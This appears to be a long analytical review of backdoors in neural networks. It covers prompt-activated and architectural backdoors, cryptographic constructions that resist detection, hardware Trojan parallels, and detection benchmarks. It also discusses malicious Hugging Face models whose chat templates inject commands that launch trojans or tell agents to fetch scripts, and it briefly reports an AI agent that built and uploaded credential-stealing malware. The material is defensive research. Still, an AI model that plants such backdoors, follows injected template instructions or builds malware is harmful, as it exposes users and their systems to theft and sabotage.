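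In *BadBone*, Yang, Wen and colleagues (2026) created a backdoor that activates only when both a learned prompt and a trigger (a white square in the corner) are present. The malicious provider imitates the customer's adaptation and adjusts the backbone's weights, but does not interfere with the customer's own prompt learning. The backdoor is entirely in the weights, so it provides direct evidence only about weight backdoors.

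The adapted ResNet50 model assigned 98.7% of triggered CIFAR-10 images to the attacker's class, compared with 12.4% for a clean backbone. Without the prompt, the backdoored backbone assigned 0.10% of triggered ImageNet images to the target class, the same as a clean backbone.

The evidence for complete dormancy is weaker than this suggests. The paper also reports that, with the trigger alone, the backdoored ResNet50 misclassified 24.2% of ImageNet images, the same share as the clean model. But the backdoored model's reported accuracy without the trigger was 72.0%, an error rate of 28.0%. If both figures were right, adding the trigger, a white square, would have improved its accuracy by 3.8 percentage points. The table may list the clean model's result for both models.

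According to Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model*, Neural Cleanse and Artificial Brain Stimulation rated all six poisoned models as clean. MNTD, which trains a classifier to tell clean from backdoored models by their answers, recognised the larger BiT models with high probability but missed most of the ResNets. CLP, a method for removing backdoors, suppressed the backdoor but left the model too damaged to use, and D-BR, another removal method, failed to remove it. Help Net Security attributes the scans' failure to the backdoor being inactive when the tools ran.

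A defender could scan again after adaptation by learning a prompt for the intended task, freezing it and scanning the model and prompt together. The trigger is then a small patch that works on images of every class, which is the kind Neural Cleanse was designed to find. Yang and colleagues needed about 30 seconds for each round of prompt learning on one graphics card, so 100 rounds would take less than an hour.

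The prompt would not have to match the attacker's exactly. When Yang and colleagues replaced the border with a fixed patch, the attack still succeeded 97.3% of the time. It also succeeded 79.3% of the time after preparation on a completely different task, recognising gender from faces, although the adapted model was almost useless. A backdoor that works with so many prompts should be easy for a tester to activate, but this is an inference from the attack results. Help Net Security's account mentions no scan after adaptation. It does list new tests that the researchers propose, including applying the prompt and the trigger separately and comparing results across several tasks.

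Accuracy on clean images might also reveal the attack. The backdoored ResNet50 was about four percentage points less accurate on ImageNet than the public version. After adaptation, it classified 91.0% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, against 51.6% for the clean backbone, because the attacker had already trained it on similar images. A customer would probably welcome this result, but a defender who tried the same prompt method on the official ResNet50 would find the gap in accuracy hard to explain.

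An architectural backdoor could use a similar pair of conditions. If the toy gate also required a certain kind of border, it would stay inactive in every scan without that border. The gate resembles BadBone only for methods that run the model. BadBone adds no operators, but the two-condition gate is in the graph before anyone adapts the model, so a static search can find it whether or not either condition holds.

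### The precedent in hardware

Chip designers have dealt with the same problem for longer. A hardware Trojan is a malicious circuit hidden in a larger one that usually stays inactive until a rare event triggers it. *Hardware Trojan with Frequency Modulation* (2020) describes one by Krieg, Wolf and Jantsch with timing similar to BadBone's. It becomes active only when a software tool generates the final configuration for a reprogrammable chip, so tests of the earlier design raise no suspicion.

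An early hardware Trojan detector by Hicks and colleagues searched for unused circuits, and Waksman and colleagues extended the idea to nearly unused ones with a tool called FANCI. As *Validation of Hardware Security and Trust* (2018) explains, FANCI estimates how strongly each internal signal's inputs affect its value and reports the inputs whose influence falls below a threshold. It analyzes the design itself, so incomplete tests do not affect its results. The threshold is hard to choose because a low one can miss Trojans and a high one flags many harmless circuits.

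The next step was DeTrust, a method for designing Trojans whose parts stay above the threshold. Suppose a secret 32-bit code triggers a Trojan. If one circuit compares all 32 bits, changing one bit affects the result only when the other 31 are correct, which happens in one case in about 2.1 billion. FANCI would flag such a weak influence. If four circuits each check eight bits and the chip stores their results, each bit affects its circuit's result in one case in 128. The circuit that combines the four results depends on each of them in one case in eight. Every part now looks fairly ordinary, although the complete trigger is as rare as before.

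Other Trojans exploit the opposite assumption, that a Trojan never fires during testing. *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Hardware Trojans Design* (2016) describes a small adder whose Trojan outputs zero when both inputs are zero. Zero is the correct sum, so the Trojan fires without causing a visible error. The toy gate does the same when a test image with a white corner already belongs to class t. A tool that lists only the branches that stayed inactive during testing would then miss the gate.

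Researchers developed detectors in response. *Node-wise Hardware Trojan Detection Based on Graph Learning* (2021) trains a program to recognise suspicious nodes in the circuit's graph. *Design for Assurance* (2023) describes a procedure for reprogrammable chips that uses coverage analysis to find suspicious logic cells, proves properties of these cells to recover the trigger condition, and then reconfigures them so that the Trojan cannot activate. A defender of neural networks could likewise start with static graph inspection, continue with solver-based proofs, and then remove a branch.

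In one respect, distributed triggers are easier to analyse in neural networks than in chips. A chip can collect the parts of a trigger over many clock cycles, so an analysis of a single cycle may miss the combination. An ONNX graph is acyclic, so a classifier that keeps no data between runs has to detect the whole trigger in one pass. A joint analysis of that pass therefore includes every part of the detector that is in the graph. This does not hold for language models that keep a cache, because a backdoor can recognise one part of its trigger in the first run, store a marker and detect the rest in later runs.

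## What cryptography says about undetectable backdoors

An attacker who splits a trigger detector into pieces makes it harder to find, but a better tool may still find it. Cryptography can give the attacker something stronger, a proof that no practical tool will succeed. Childress and colleagues summarise the best-known result of this kind by writing that even full access to a model may not allow reliable detection. That holds for some models, but "undetectable" has three meanings, and proving one does not prove the others:

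- A backdoor is *black-box undetectable* if a defender who can only run the model cannot tell it from a clean one.
- It is *unelicitable* if a defender who has the whole model file cannot find an input that activates the backdoor, even if they can see that it exists.
- It is *white-box undetectable* if a defender who has the whole file cannot tell whether it contains a backdoor.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, defined the black-box and white-box versions precisely. Their attacker has two procedures. One trains a model and also produces a secret key. The other uses the key to change an input slightly so that the model's answer flips. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test A can separate these models from the models that a particular honest training procedure produces. If A outputs 1 for "suspicious", the difference

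|P[A(backdoored model) = 1] − P[A(clean model) = 1]|

must be negligible. This means that it shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n² or any other fixed power as the security parameter n, such as the length of the key, grows. In the black-box version A can only send inputs to the model, while in the white-box version it receives all the weights and connections.

Whether an architectural backdoor is white-box undetectable depends on the honest procedure it is compared with. If honest training produces a standard ResNet and the attacker's version has an extra branch, counting operators distinguishes the two, so the backdoor is not white-box undetectable.

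### A backdoor locked with a signature

Goldwasser and colleagues begin with a simple checksum. The attacker divides the input numbers into n groups and adds a component that checks whether each group has an odd or even number of non-negative values. If all n results match a stored list, the component overrides the model's answer. With 40 groups, an input has about a one in 1.1 trillion chance of matching a randomly chosen list, so a machine that tries 10,000 inputs a second needs about three and a half years on average to find a match. This hides the backdoor from a defender who can only query the model, but it does not make the backdoor unelicitable, because a defender who reads the network can see the list and make any input match by changing the sign of at most one number in each group.

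A digital signature closes this gap. The attacker signs messages with a private key, and anyone can check the signatures with a public key, but nobody can produce a valid signature without the private key. The attacker puts the check and the public key in the model, which treats every input as a message w, a single bit y and a possible signature σ. If h is the original classifier, the backdoored one computes

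(−1)^y if σ is a valid signature of (w, y), and h(w, y, σ) otherwise

The two models differ only on inputs with a valid signature, so an efficient search that found such an input would forge a signature. This remains true when the defender has the file, because the file contains only the public key. The backdoor is therefore black-box undetectable and unelicitable. Someone who records triggered inputs also cannot use them to make new ones. The construction works for any classifier if secure signature schemes exist.

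The backdoor is not white-box undetectable, and Goldwasser and colleagues say that someone who has the model may be able to tell that it is backdoored. They show that a four-layer network can carry out the check, so the check is easy to fit beside a deep classifier, but they do not prove that it looks natural there.

They also prove that an attacker can rewrite any network so that gradient descent never changes it. The rewrite adds one layer and moderately increases the network's size. The rewritten network is redundant enough that changing any single weight leaves the output the same, so every gradient is zero. An owner who fine-tuned the model would see that no weight had changed, which should arouse suspicion. Resetting all the weights would destroy the redundancy, but an attacker who builds the check from fixed operators, like those of the toy gate, doesn't need this redundancy.

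### Where the check appears

*Interactive Simulations of Backdoors in Neural Networks* (Bajcsy and Bros, 2024) describes a browser tool from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology that lets users see such checks. Its networks have at most 64 nodes and classify points on a plane as blue or orange. The tool uses a simple checksum of a number's digits in place of the signature.

In one simulation, an added component calculates the checksum of an input coordinate and flips the final answer if the result equals a secret number. The component creates a second path from the input to the output, which the path search described earlier should find. The checksum has only 256 possible values, so ordinary points can match by accident. With 113 as the secret number, 13 test points changed class. Ordinary points would practically never pass a real signature check by accident.

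In another simulation, Bajcsy and Bros put the checksum inside the ReLU function. The network's nodes and edges stay the same, and the code gains only a function call and an "if" statement. In their example, changing one coordinate from about −0.28759968 to −0.28759969 flips the answer. A tool that compares only layer names and connections would miss the change. But ONNX's standard ReLU operator contains no checksum, so a faithful export would have to include extra operators or a custom one. If the attacker has instead altered the library that runs ReLU, the defender has to inspect that library.

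The simulations show where a check might be placed, but not how secure it would be. When each checksum had ten possible values, a random search needed only about 9,700 attempts to satisfy four nodes at once.

A defender who finds a signature check can safely delete it without triggering it first. If, as the attacker's proof implies, nobody without the private key can find an input on which the backdoored and clean models differ, removing the check will not change any answer that an honest user sees.

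### Cryptographic circuits in language models

*Unelicitable Backdoors via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits* (2024), by Draguns, Gritsevskiy and colleagues, applies cryptography to transformers, the type of network behind most language models. A hash function turns a text of any length into a number of fixed length, and for a good hash function nobody knows a practical way to find a text that produces a given number. This illustrates why a backdoor built from a cryptographic circuit can resist a defender who has the whole model.

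Suppose the attacker chooses a secret phrase t and stores only its hash, H(t). For each input x, the trigger detector checks whether

H(x) = H(t)

The defender can read the circuit and the stored hash, but recovering the phrase requires finding a text with that hash, which the hash function makes hard. A random guess matches a 256-bit hash about once in 2²⁵⁶ attempts. Fuzzing and trigger inversion have no partial success to build on, because changing one letter of the text changes about half of the hash's bits.

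This protection depends on the attacker choosing an unpredictable phrase. If t is an ordinary word, the defender can find it in seconds by hashing a dictionary. The phrase also stops being secret once the attacker uses it on a server that keeps logs, whereas each signature is valid for only one message.

The circuit itself remains in the model. Hash functions repeatedly shift and combine individual bits, which language modelling rarely requires, so a long chain of these operators should stand out in the graph. An attacker could write the same calculations as ordinary matrix multiplications, but the weights would probably look different from trained ones. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) groups the transformer paper with work that has no proof of undetectability.

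### Tampering with random numbers

To achieve white-box undetectability, Goldwasser and colleagues add nothing to the model's structure. They use a training method called random Fourier features, in which the first layer consists of random numbers and the owner trains only the layer after it. The classifier's answer is the sign of

Σ wᵢ · cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ))

where training sets the weights wᵢ, while the vectors gᵢ and offsets bᵢ are random. The attacker follows the procedure exactly, except that they draw the random vectors from a different distribution. For these vectors there is a secret key k that shifts every angle by almost exactly half a turn when the attacker adds it to the input. Half a turn reverses the sign of a cosine, so the whole sum changes sign. If three cosines are 0.9, −0.4 and 0.2, and their weights are 1, 2 and 1, the sum is 0.3. With the key it becomes −0.3, and the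 classifier gives the opposite answer.

The proof relies on the hardness of continuous learning with errors, the problem of telling whether a set of vectors is random or has a hidden periodic pattern. Anyone with an efficient test for the backdoor could solve this problem by training a classifier on top of the vectors in the usual way and applying the test. Earlier research showed that the problem is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Much of modern encryption relies on the hardness of these lattice problems. A similar construction for networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs relies instead on the hardness of sparse principal component analysis.

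The result covers networks with one hidden layer whose random part the owner does not train further. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether such a backdoor can survive gradient descent on that layer. An undetectable backdoor can also still be elicited. According to Bogdanov and colleagues, someone without the key can efficiently find changes to the input that are even more effective than the attacker's. Finding such a change is not evidence of a backdoor, because the clean models have the same weakness.

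This backdoor is in the weights, but it becomes architectural if a published design includes the "random" layer as fixed constants. Retraining the output weights then does not remove it, because the key reverses the sign of every cosine whatever those weights are. The owner can avoid this by redrawing the layer with their own random number generator before training. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest related precautions for customers who outsource training, such as supplying the random numbers themselves or having several servers generate them jointly.

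Kalavasis and colleagues (2024) tried to extend white-box undetectability to more kinds of model using indistinguishability obfuscation, a method of scrambling programs. Bogdanov and colleagues point out that this method is far too inefficient for practical use and that the clean models must also contain scrambled circuits. The backdoored model is therefore hard to recognise only among clean models that also look unusual.

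### The 2026 theorem

Bogdanov and colleagues prove a stronger form of white-box undetectability for networks with many layers. Three conditions define the networks:

- The first layer multiplies the input by a fixed matrix A of random numbers from a normal distribution. The matrix has m rows and n columns, with m much smaller than n, so it compresses the input.
- The remaining layers are bi-Lipschitz, which means that they can stretch or shrink the distance between two points only within fixed limits.
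- The inputs are whole numbers from a limited range, such as brightness values from 0 to 255.

Many common models do not meet these conditions. An ordinary ReLU reduces the distance between any two negative numbers to zero, so Bogdanov and colleagues use leaky ReLU, which keeps a small fraction of each negative number. A typical classifier also breaks the second condition when it reduces hundreds of features to ten class scores. For their demonstration on small pictures of clothing, they therefore trained a network that outputs embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the images.

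The backdoor is a secret vector z of +1s and −1s for which Az is almost zero. If one row of A is (0.7, 1.2, 0.9, 0.4), its product with z = (+1, −1, +1, −1) is exactly zero. Adding z to the input (10, 20, 30, 40) gives (11, 19, 31, 39), and the row produces 74 in both cases. When this works for all rows, the later layers receive nearly the same numbers for x and x + z. The attacker can thus make the model give nearly the same output for two different inputs, but this is not the same as forcing a chosen label.

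The theorem states that every efficient training procedure for such networks has a backdoored version with two properties. The total variation distance between the clean and backdoored models is at most about √(m/n), ignoring logarithmic factors. This distance is the greatest advantage that any test can have, even with unlimited computing power. The attacker's pairs are also closer together than any pair that an efficient search can find, by a factor of at least roughly

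2^(n/m) / (β√(nm))

where β measures how unevenly the later layers can distort distances. This second property assumes that no efficient algorithm can find a suitable vector for a random matrix, which again follows from the hardness of lattice problems.

To plant the backdoor, the attacker chooses a vector z, then draws random rows whose product with z is tiny. This favours matrices with many such vectors, but Bogdanov and colleagues prove that nearly all random matrices have about the same number of them, so the bias is small. Unlimited computing power would therefore not help much with detection, because an exhaustive search would find a suitable vector in a clean matrix too.

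The distortion changes the sum of the squared entries, which averages mn in a clean matrix and about m less in a backdoored one. The clothing network has a 256 × 784 matrix, so the averages are 200,704 and about 200,448, with a standard deviation of about 630. A cut-off halfway between would flag roughly 58% of backdoored matrices and 42% of clean ones. This test is too unreliable for checking a single model, but it shows that the guarantee is modest at this size.

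In a separate experiment, three search algorithms looked for vectors that A shortens, using matrices with 100 columns and 10 to 30 rows. After multiplication by A, the best vectors they found were still 200 to 400 million times longer than the planted one. These planted vectors were much stronger than the theorem allows, and Bogdanov and colleagues acknowledge that such models may be statistically distinguishable from clean ones. They think it plausible that every efficient test would still fail to distinguish them, but they have not proved it.

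### Which methods each result limits

| Backdoor | Static graph inspection | Fuzzing and trigger search | Solver-based proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature check | Can find the check | Cannot find a trigger | Cannot settle whether the check can fire |
| Hash circuit | Can find the circuit | Cannot find an unpredictable trigger | Cannot settle whether the circuit can fire |
| Tampered random features | Finds nothing | Cannot tell the model from a clean one | Cannot certify even clean models |
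| Colliding inputs | Finds almost nothing | Cannot find a pair as close as the attacker's | Cannot rule out pairs, since clean models have them too |

A solver cannot prove that a signature check never fires, because the attacker can make it fire. To find a counterexample, the solver would have to forge a signature. This obstacle is more specific than the NP-completeness of verification, which concerns only the worst case.

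If an efficient verifier could prove that no small input change flips the answer of a clean random-features model, it could also be used to detect backdoors. The proof would always fail for a backdoored model, because the key provides such a change. The theorem rules out this kind of detection, so Goldwasser and colleagues regard undetectable backdoors as an obstacle to certifying any model's robustness.

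None of these results limits the Batch Isolation Checker, whose proof that users cannot affect each other does not depend on the trigger.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Defenders can also try to make a backdoor harmless without first detecting it. In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues analysed one such method, smoothing, which adds random noise to several copies of an input and averages the model's outputs. The average cannot change abruptly, so a trigger much smaller than the noise has little effect. Noise would also spoil most signatures, which need every bit correct. But an attacker who knows the amount of noise can use a larger trigger or an error-correcting code, and the defender cannot keep adding noise without losing accuracy.

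*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) identifies a further weakness. An attacker who wants a wrong answer for one input can corrupt the model's answers for everything near it, so that all the noisy copies produce the same wrong answer. The paper's method instead queries the model on inputs far from the suspicious one.

Suppose the correct answer is 2x + 1, and the model is right almost everywhere but returns 50 at x = 0. The defender queries the model at x = 4 and x = 6, gets 9 and 13, and extends the straight line through those points back to x = 0. This gives the correct answer, 1. The defender repeats the process with other random points and takes the median, so that a few corrupted answers cannot determine the result.

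The defender chooses pairs of points on a line through the suspicious input. Each point on its own must look like a random ordinary input, so the attacker cannot corrupt many of them without making the model visibly inaccurate. Small errors grow along the line, so to guarantee an error of at most δ, the basic method needs a model that is accurate to within δ/(20n) on most inputs, where n is the number of values in each input. The number of queries does not depend on n, whereas learning a linear function from scratch takes more examples as n grows. The method also extends to polynomials.

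They also show how to build a complete clean model when the inputs are random +1s and −1s and a few strong patterns largely determine the correct answer, as in a shallow decision tree. An algorithm queries the suspect model to find which patterns matter, and the defender then estimates each pattern's strength from their own labelled data. The attacker's special cases do not carry over into the new model.

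These methods only query the model, so they work the same way whether the backdoor is in the weights, the graph or the compiled program. They require a model that is accurate on average, which the defender can check with a random labelled sample. The defender must also know how the inputs are distributed and that the correct answers follow a pattern of the required kind, and an attacker must not be able to influence either. The security guarantee is that the final answer will be essentially the same whichever accurate model the defender starts with, but that answer may still be wrong for some inputs.

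The assumption about the correct answers is the main obstacle in practice. Whether a photograph shows a cat is not close to a linear function of its pixels, and nobody knows a simple formula for the right reply to a question. Goldwasser and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence that such techniques could eventually protect real systems.

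## What scans of public models and existing benchmarks show

Researchers built nearly all the backdoors described so far. Hugging Face, where companies and hobbyists share more than three million model repositories, is the obvious place to check whether attackers have put architectural backdoors into models that people download. Security companies scan these repositories, but one widely quoted set of results, which seems to show tens of thousands of backdoored models, also covers many other threats, and nobody has published how many of the findings concern architecture.

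### What Guardian counted

Since October 2024, Hugging Face has used Guardian, a tool from the security company Protect AI, alongside its own scanning system to check the files in public repositories. According to Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned*, by 1 April 2025 Guardian had scanned 4.47 million model versions in 1.41 million repositories and flagged 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious issues" in 51,700 models. No later total seems to be public.

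These issues include every kind of threat that Guardian looks for. Some files run code when loaded, and some archives can write to other parts of the disk when unpacked. Protect AI also flags any file that can run arbitrary code, whatever the code appears to do, because attackers can make harmful code look innocent. A flag therefore does not mean that anyone has found an attack. In an earlier scan of more than 400,000 models, Protect AI found 3,354 that used functions able to run arbitrary code.

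Childress and colleagues describe the Guardian figures in two incompatible ways. The introduction to their survey presents all 352,000 issues as "architectural-backdoor–like sub-graphs" and as real-world evidence. A few pages later, they call the flagged models suspicious rather than confirmed, and note that no public analysis has shown the suspicious branches can be triggered. The later description is better, but it too places the total next to the architectural findings without separating them. It also quotes Protect AI as having "identified additional architectural backdoors". In Protect AI's report, those words introduce an item about support for more file formats, such as TensorFlow, and the item mentions no backdoored models.

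### PAIT-ONNX-200 and the football players

Guardian's signature for architectural backdoors in ONNX files is PAIT-ONNX-200, and a newer one, PAIT-TF-200, covers TensorFlow. Palo Alto Networks now publishes the database of results. The company's *Understanding Model Threats* describes an architectural backdoor as "typically a parallel path from model input to model output" and says that a flagged model contains one. It does not explain how the scanner recognises such a path or how often it is wrong. The scanner's results are less definite, as all the PAIT-ONNX-200 models discussed below are marked "Suspicious". The company's *Reporting New Threats* lists this category alongside Safe and Unsafe, and says users can dispute findings.

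If the scanner follows that definition closely, it will raise the same false alarms and miss the same backdoors as the path searches described earlier.

The survey's example of a flagged model is SoccerTwos.onnx. SoccerTwos is a simulated football game in which small teams of software players learn by trial and error, using a toolkit called Unity ML-Agents. Several people have trained their own players and uploaded different files under the same name, and Hugging Face marks ONNX files in many of these uploads as suspicious. The file is 1.77 megabytes in *i-pj / poca-SoccerTwos* and 9.83 megabytes in *KayabaEngine / poca-SoccerTwos*. Those two repositories and two others, *toinsson / poca-SoccerTwos-Base* and *katk31 / poca-SoccerTwos*, had 21 suspicious files in total.

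Four hobbyists are unlikely to have planted the same kind of backdoor independently, so it is more likely that the toolkit writes something matching the signature into every graph it exports. Many game-playing models, for example, receive a list of forbidden moves as an extra input and block those moves just before the output, which would be a parallel path by the scanner's definition. Nobody seems to have published a check of whether this explains the SoccerTwos flags.

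In the last two repositories, Hugging Face marks the ONNX files as suspicious but the matching PyTorch files as safe. One of the PyTorch files probably contains weights without a graph, because its listed imports are only those needed to rebuild arrays of numbers and a dictionary. A scanner that looks for suspicious graphs would have nothing to inspect in that file, so the different results don't necessarily mean that something went wrong during export.

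The signature has also flagged other game-playing models, including those in Palo Alto Networks' reports *dyingc / ppo-SnowballTarget* and *crowbarmassage / ppo-Pyramids*, both in October 2024. That month, Protect AI's report *uwg / upscaler* rated the repository "Safe" overall but listed PAIT-ONNX-200 as suspicious. By December, the overall rating had changed to "Suspicious". The signature was still in use in July 2026, when it flagged a repository in Palo Alto Networks' report *nvidia / GEAR-SONIC*.

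A defender could test the export explanation in an afternoon by installing an official copy of the toolkit, training a new SoccerTwos player, exporting it and scanning the result. If the scanner flags this file too, the flag alone is no reason to suspect the other uploads. A graph diff against the new file could also show whether any of the uploads contains something extra.

No one appears to have demonstrated a working trigger in any public model flagged with PAIT-ONNX-200. Ring and Divyanshu showed that a trigger still worked after export to ONNX, but in a model they had backdoored themselves. JFrog has its own category for backdoored ONNX models, but illustrates it with a hypothetical example involving a red pixel rather than a public case. The flagged models may all be harmless, or some may contain triggers nobody has looked for.

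### The malicious models of November 2026

Two reports in late November 2026 described models on Hugging Face that were certainly malicious. Neither attack used the structure of a neural network.

The first came from a security project called Malspark. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scan covered all 3,273,389 public model repositories on 26 November and found five malicious ones. People had downloaded the five models 2,428 times by the time the findings came out, although one person can account for several downloads.

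All five were language models in GGUF, a format for running models on a personal computer. In two of them, the attacker had added a Windows program after the end of the weights, in a part of the file that the software loading the model does not read. Because the program could not start by itself, the attacker also changed the chat template, a small script stored with the model that formats each conversation before the model reads it. The altered template made the model begin every reply with a command that would unpack and start the hidden program. According to *Скачанные нейросети сами предлагают запустить троян* (2026), chatting with the model was harmless unless the user ran that command. If the user did, the program could steal saved passwords, record keystrokes and take pictures with the webcam.

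The other three models targeted AI agents that can run commands on a computer. 黃 reports in *免費本地AI藏致命木馬* that these files contained no hidden program. When their templates detected ordinary phrases such as "What is", they inserted a false instruction to download and run a script. Malspark could not recover the script.

Like an architectural backdoor, each of these three templates uses a fixed rule that checks the input for a trigger and then changes the model's behaviour. Fine-tuning the weights would not remove the rule if the owner kept the template. But the rule is in a text script outside the network, where a defender can read or replace it without analysing any operators. A GGUF file normally stores weights and settings but no computational graph, and the program that runs the model supplies the operators. Malspark's free scanner, gguf-radar, checks the template and the data stored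 after the weights, so its results don't measure how many ONNX files contain architectural backdoors.

The attacker changed the first two templates on 26 November, days after uploading the models, so a scan at the time of upload could have found the hidden program but not the instruction to run it. A user who kept using a version they had already checked would not have received the new template.

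Template counts also depend on what the scanner treats as malicious. *Canary*, an audit of 185,000 GGUF models, claims to have found 24 malicious templates with no false positives. Its developer did the counting, and the audit may have taken place at a different time, so its count does not contradict Malspark's count of five.

JFrog published the second report on 24 November. According to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), an AI agent had uploaded a fake Llama model whose files stole passwords and access keys. The model's settings file directed the loading software to the attacker's Python code, which ran if the user allowed the model to supply its own code. Two other files could run the same code in older or carelessly configured versions of PyTorch, and the chat template contained code meant to escape its restricted environment. The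 agent tested the model on its own machine and accidentally published its own keys.

A second model from the same account had no weights, so it had no trained network in which to hide a backdoor. Hugging Face gave no warning about the model, but disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day. JFrog found no sign that the attack had reached a real victim.

Other recent cases also involved ordinary malware. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository* (2026) describes a copy of an OpenAI release with more than 200,000 downloads. The copy included a script that installed a password stealer. TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages* reports another campaign, in which 3,501 demonstration pages led visitors to a similar program.

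An attacker who wants passwords has little reason to build a backdoor into a graph, because a script can steal them directly. Architectural backdoors suit aims such as making a camera misread one licence plate. The victim might see only an ordinary mistake, so the lack of reported cases is weaker evidence of safety than it would be for malware that empties bank accounts.

### How many alerts would be real

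Even a very accurate scanner would produce mostly false alarms if architectural backdoors are rare. If 100 of the 1.41 million repositories contained one, a scanner that detected 99% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of the others would find 99 backdoored repositories and raise about 14,100 false alarms. The number of backdoored repositories and the error rates are invented, and a real scanner would probably make more errors.

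The scanner finds 99 of the 100 backdoors. It also flags 1% of the remaining 1,409,900 repositories, which is 14,099. The share of alerts that are real is

99 / (99 + 14,099) = 99 / 14,198 ≈ 0.7%

or about one in 143. If an expert needs half an hour for each alert, checking them all takes 7,099 hours, roughly four years of full-time work.

A better detection rate hardly helps, because it can add only one more real alert. To make half of the alerts real, the scanner would have to cut its false alarms to 99, or about one in 14,000 clean repositories. To show a rate that low with 95% confidence, it would have to check about 43,000 randomly chosen clean models without a single false alarm, by the 3/n rule used earlier for inactive branches.

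These numbers may overstate the work, because false alarms often share a cause. If one export tool caused thousands of them, an expert can investigate one file and then use automated graph diffs to compare the rest with a clean export. Dismissing every file whose name is familiar from past false alarms, such as SoccerTwos, would be faster, but an attacker could then hide a real backdoor in a file with that name.

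A second test can also reduce the number of alerts. If it has the same error rates as the first, and its mistakes are unrelated to the first test's, it confirms 98 of the 99 real alerts and 141 of the 14,099 false ones, so about 41% of the remaining alerts are real. But a second program that searches for parallel paths would probably flag the same harmless graphs again. Running the model or comparing it with a clean export is more likely to provide new information.

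### What the benchmarks contain

Nobody knows which public models have backdoors, so scanning them cannot show how many a detector misses. In a benchmark, the designers plant the backdoors and record where they are, so misses can be counted. But most existing benchmarks were designed for backdoors in data or weights. Childress and colleagues write that BackdoorBench, a widely used collection of attacks and defences, has only limited coverage of structural backdoors and those added by compilers.

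TrojAI is a programme of the US intelligence research agency IARPA, for which the National Institute of Standards and Technology prepares collections of clean and backdoored models. Childress and colleagues make the more surprising claim that its Round 15, in 2024, was the first to replace triggers in the input with structural backdoors in the graph. They list these backdoors as "uncovered" under real-world incidents, next to malware on Hugging Face. Even if they are right about the round, the listing is misleading, because the organisers of a benchmark plant its backdoors on purpose.

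The survey is also inconsistent about the benchmarks' coverage. It says TrojanZoo, another collection of attacks and defences, has graph-level ground truth, but its tables list structural coverage in both TrojAI and TrojanZoo as absent or limited. Until confirmed by the benchmarks' own documentation, the survey's claims are not good evidence that anyone has tested detectors on architectural backdoors.

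In a benchmark of architectural backdoors, at least some triggers should still work after all the weights are reset and the model is retrained on clean data. The ground truth should also identify which operators in the graph form the trigger detector and the payload. If the benchmark only labels whole models as backdoored, evaluators cannot tell whether a detection tool flagged the malicious branch or a harmless mask.

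Some of the material for such a benchmark already exists. Langford and colleagues' twelve types of backdoor could serve as attacks, although they would need more varied triggers and images. The real ONNX files that Küchler and colleagues collected could help measure false alarms, if the benchmark's designers account for the 269 files that leak data between users.

### Testing several methods together

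Childress and colleagues discuss static graph inspection, fuzzing and partial formal verification as separate methods, but a careful defender would combine them. Multiplying the miss rates of inspection and fuzzing gives the share of backdoors that escape both only if a backdoor that escapes inspection is no more likely than any other to escape fuzzing. In that case, if inspection misses 10% of backdoors and fuzzing misses 20%, 2% escape both.

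The table shows how much depends on this assumption. It uses 100 backdoored models and 10,000 clean ones, and each method wrongly flags 1% of the clean models.

| Rule for raising an alert | Backdoors missed if errors are independent | Possible range | False alarms if errors are independent | Possible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either method flags the model | 2 | 0 to 10 | 199 | 100 to 200 |
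| Both methods flag the model | 28 | 20 to 30 | 1 | 0 to 100 |

Under the first rule, the two methods together may still miss ten backdoors, as many as inspection alone, if fuzzing misses the same ten. Under the second rule, they miss more than either method alone unless fuzzing misses every backdoor that inspection misses. The second rule also applies to a pipeline in which the fuzzer tests only the branches that inspection has reported, because fuzzing then cannot find a backdoor that inspection has missed.

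Inspection, fuzzing and formal verification are unlikely to miss backdoors independently of one another. A cryptographic check in the trigger detector defeats both fuzzers and solvers, and if a compiler adds that check after the defender has inspected the ONNX file, inspection misses it too. Suppose a solver misses half of the backdoors in a test, and multiplying its miss rate by those of the other two methods gives 1%. A backdoor with this compiler-added check would still escape all three methods every time.

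A fair test would therefore run the complete pipeline on every model and report each method's result for each model, to show which backdoors more than one method misses. The backdoored models should include separate, shared and interleaved paths, and backdoors inserted in the source code, during export and during compilation. The clean models should include structures that cause false alarms, such as masks, routers and the output of common export tools. Each backdoored model also needs a clean counterpart with the same architecture, training and exporter. Otherwise, a detector might score well by recognising the exporter.

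The test must also specify what the defender receives, such as a trusted reference graph, source code or gradients. Organisers could run the pipeline once with the reference graph and once without it, using the same time limit.

The results should include how often a method reaches no verdict, as well as its misses and false alarms. The Batch Isolation Checker reached no verdict on most of the files in its survey, and counting such files as safe would make any pipeline look better than it is. Organisers should also record the computing time, the hours experts spend on alerts, and how often the pipeline finds a working trigger or the operators responsible for the backdoor. The evaluation of ROSA, the fuzzer for ordinary software, measured much of this.

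Some of the attacks should be of kinds the pipeline's developers have never seen. In another part of the test, attackers should be able to run the pipeline and change their backdoors until they pass, as a real attacker could with any public scanner. The organisers should report these results separately, because an average over older attacks is weak evidence of how the pipeline would perform against an attacker who publishes only models that have already passed.

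A test on a small number of models can't establish a low miss rate. If a pipeline catches all of 50 randomly chosen backdoors of one type, its miss rate for that type could still be as high as about 6%, by the 3/n rule. To lower that bound to 1%, it would have to catch about 300 without a miss.
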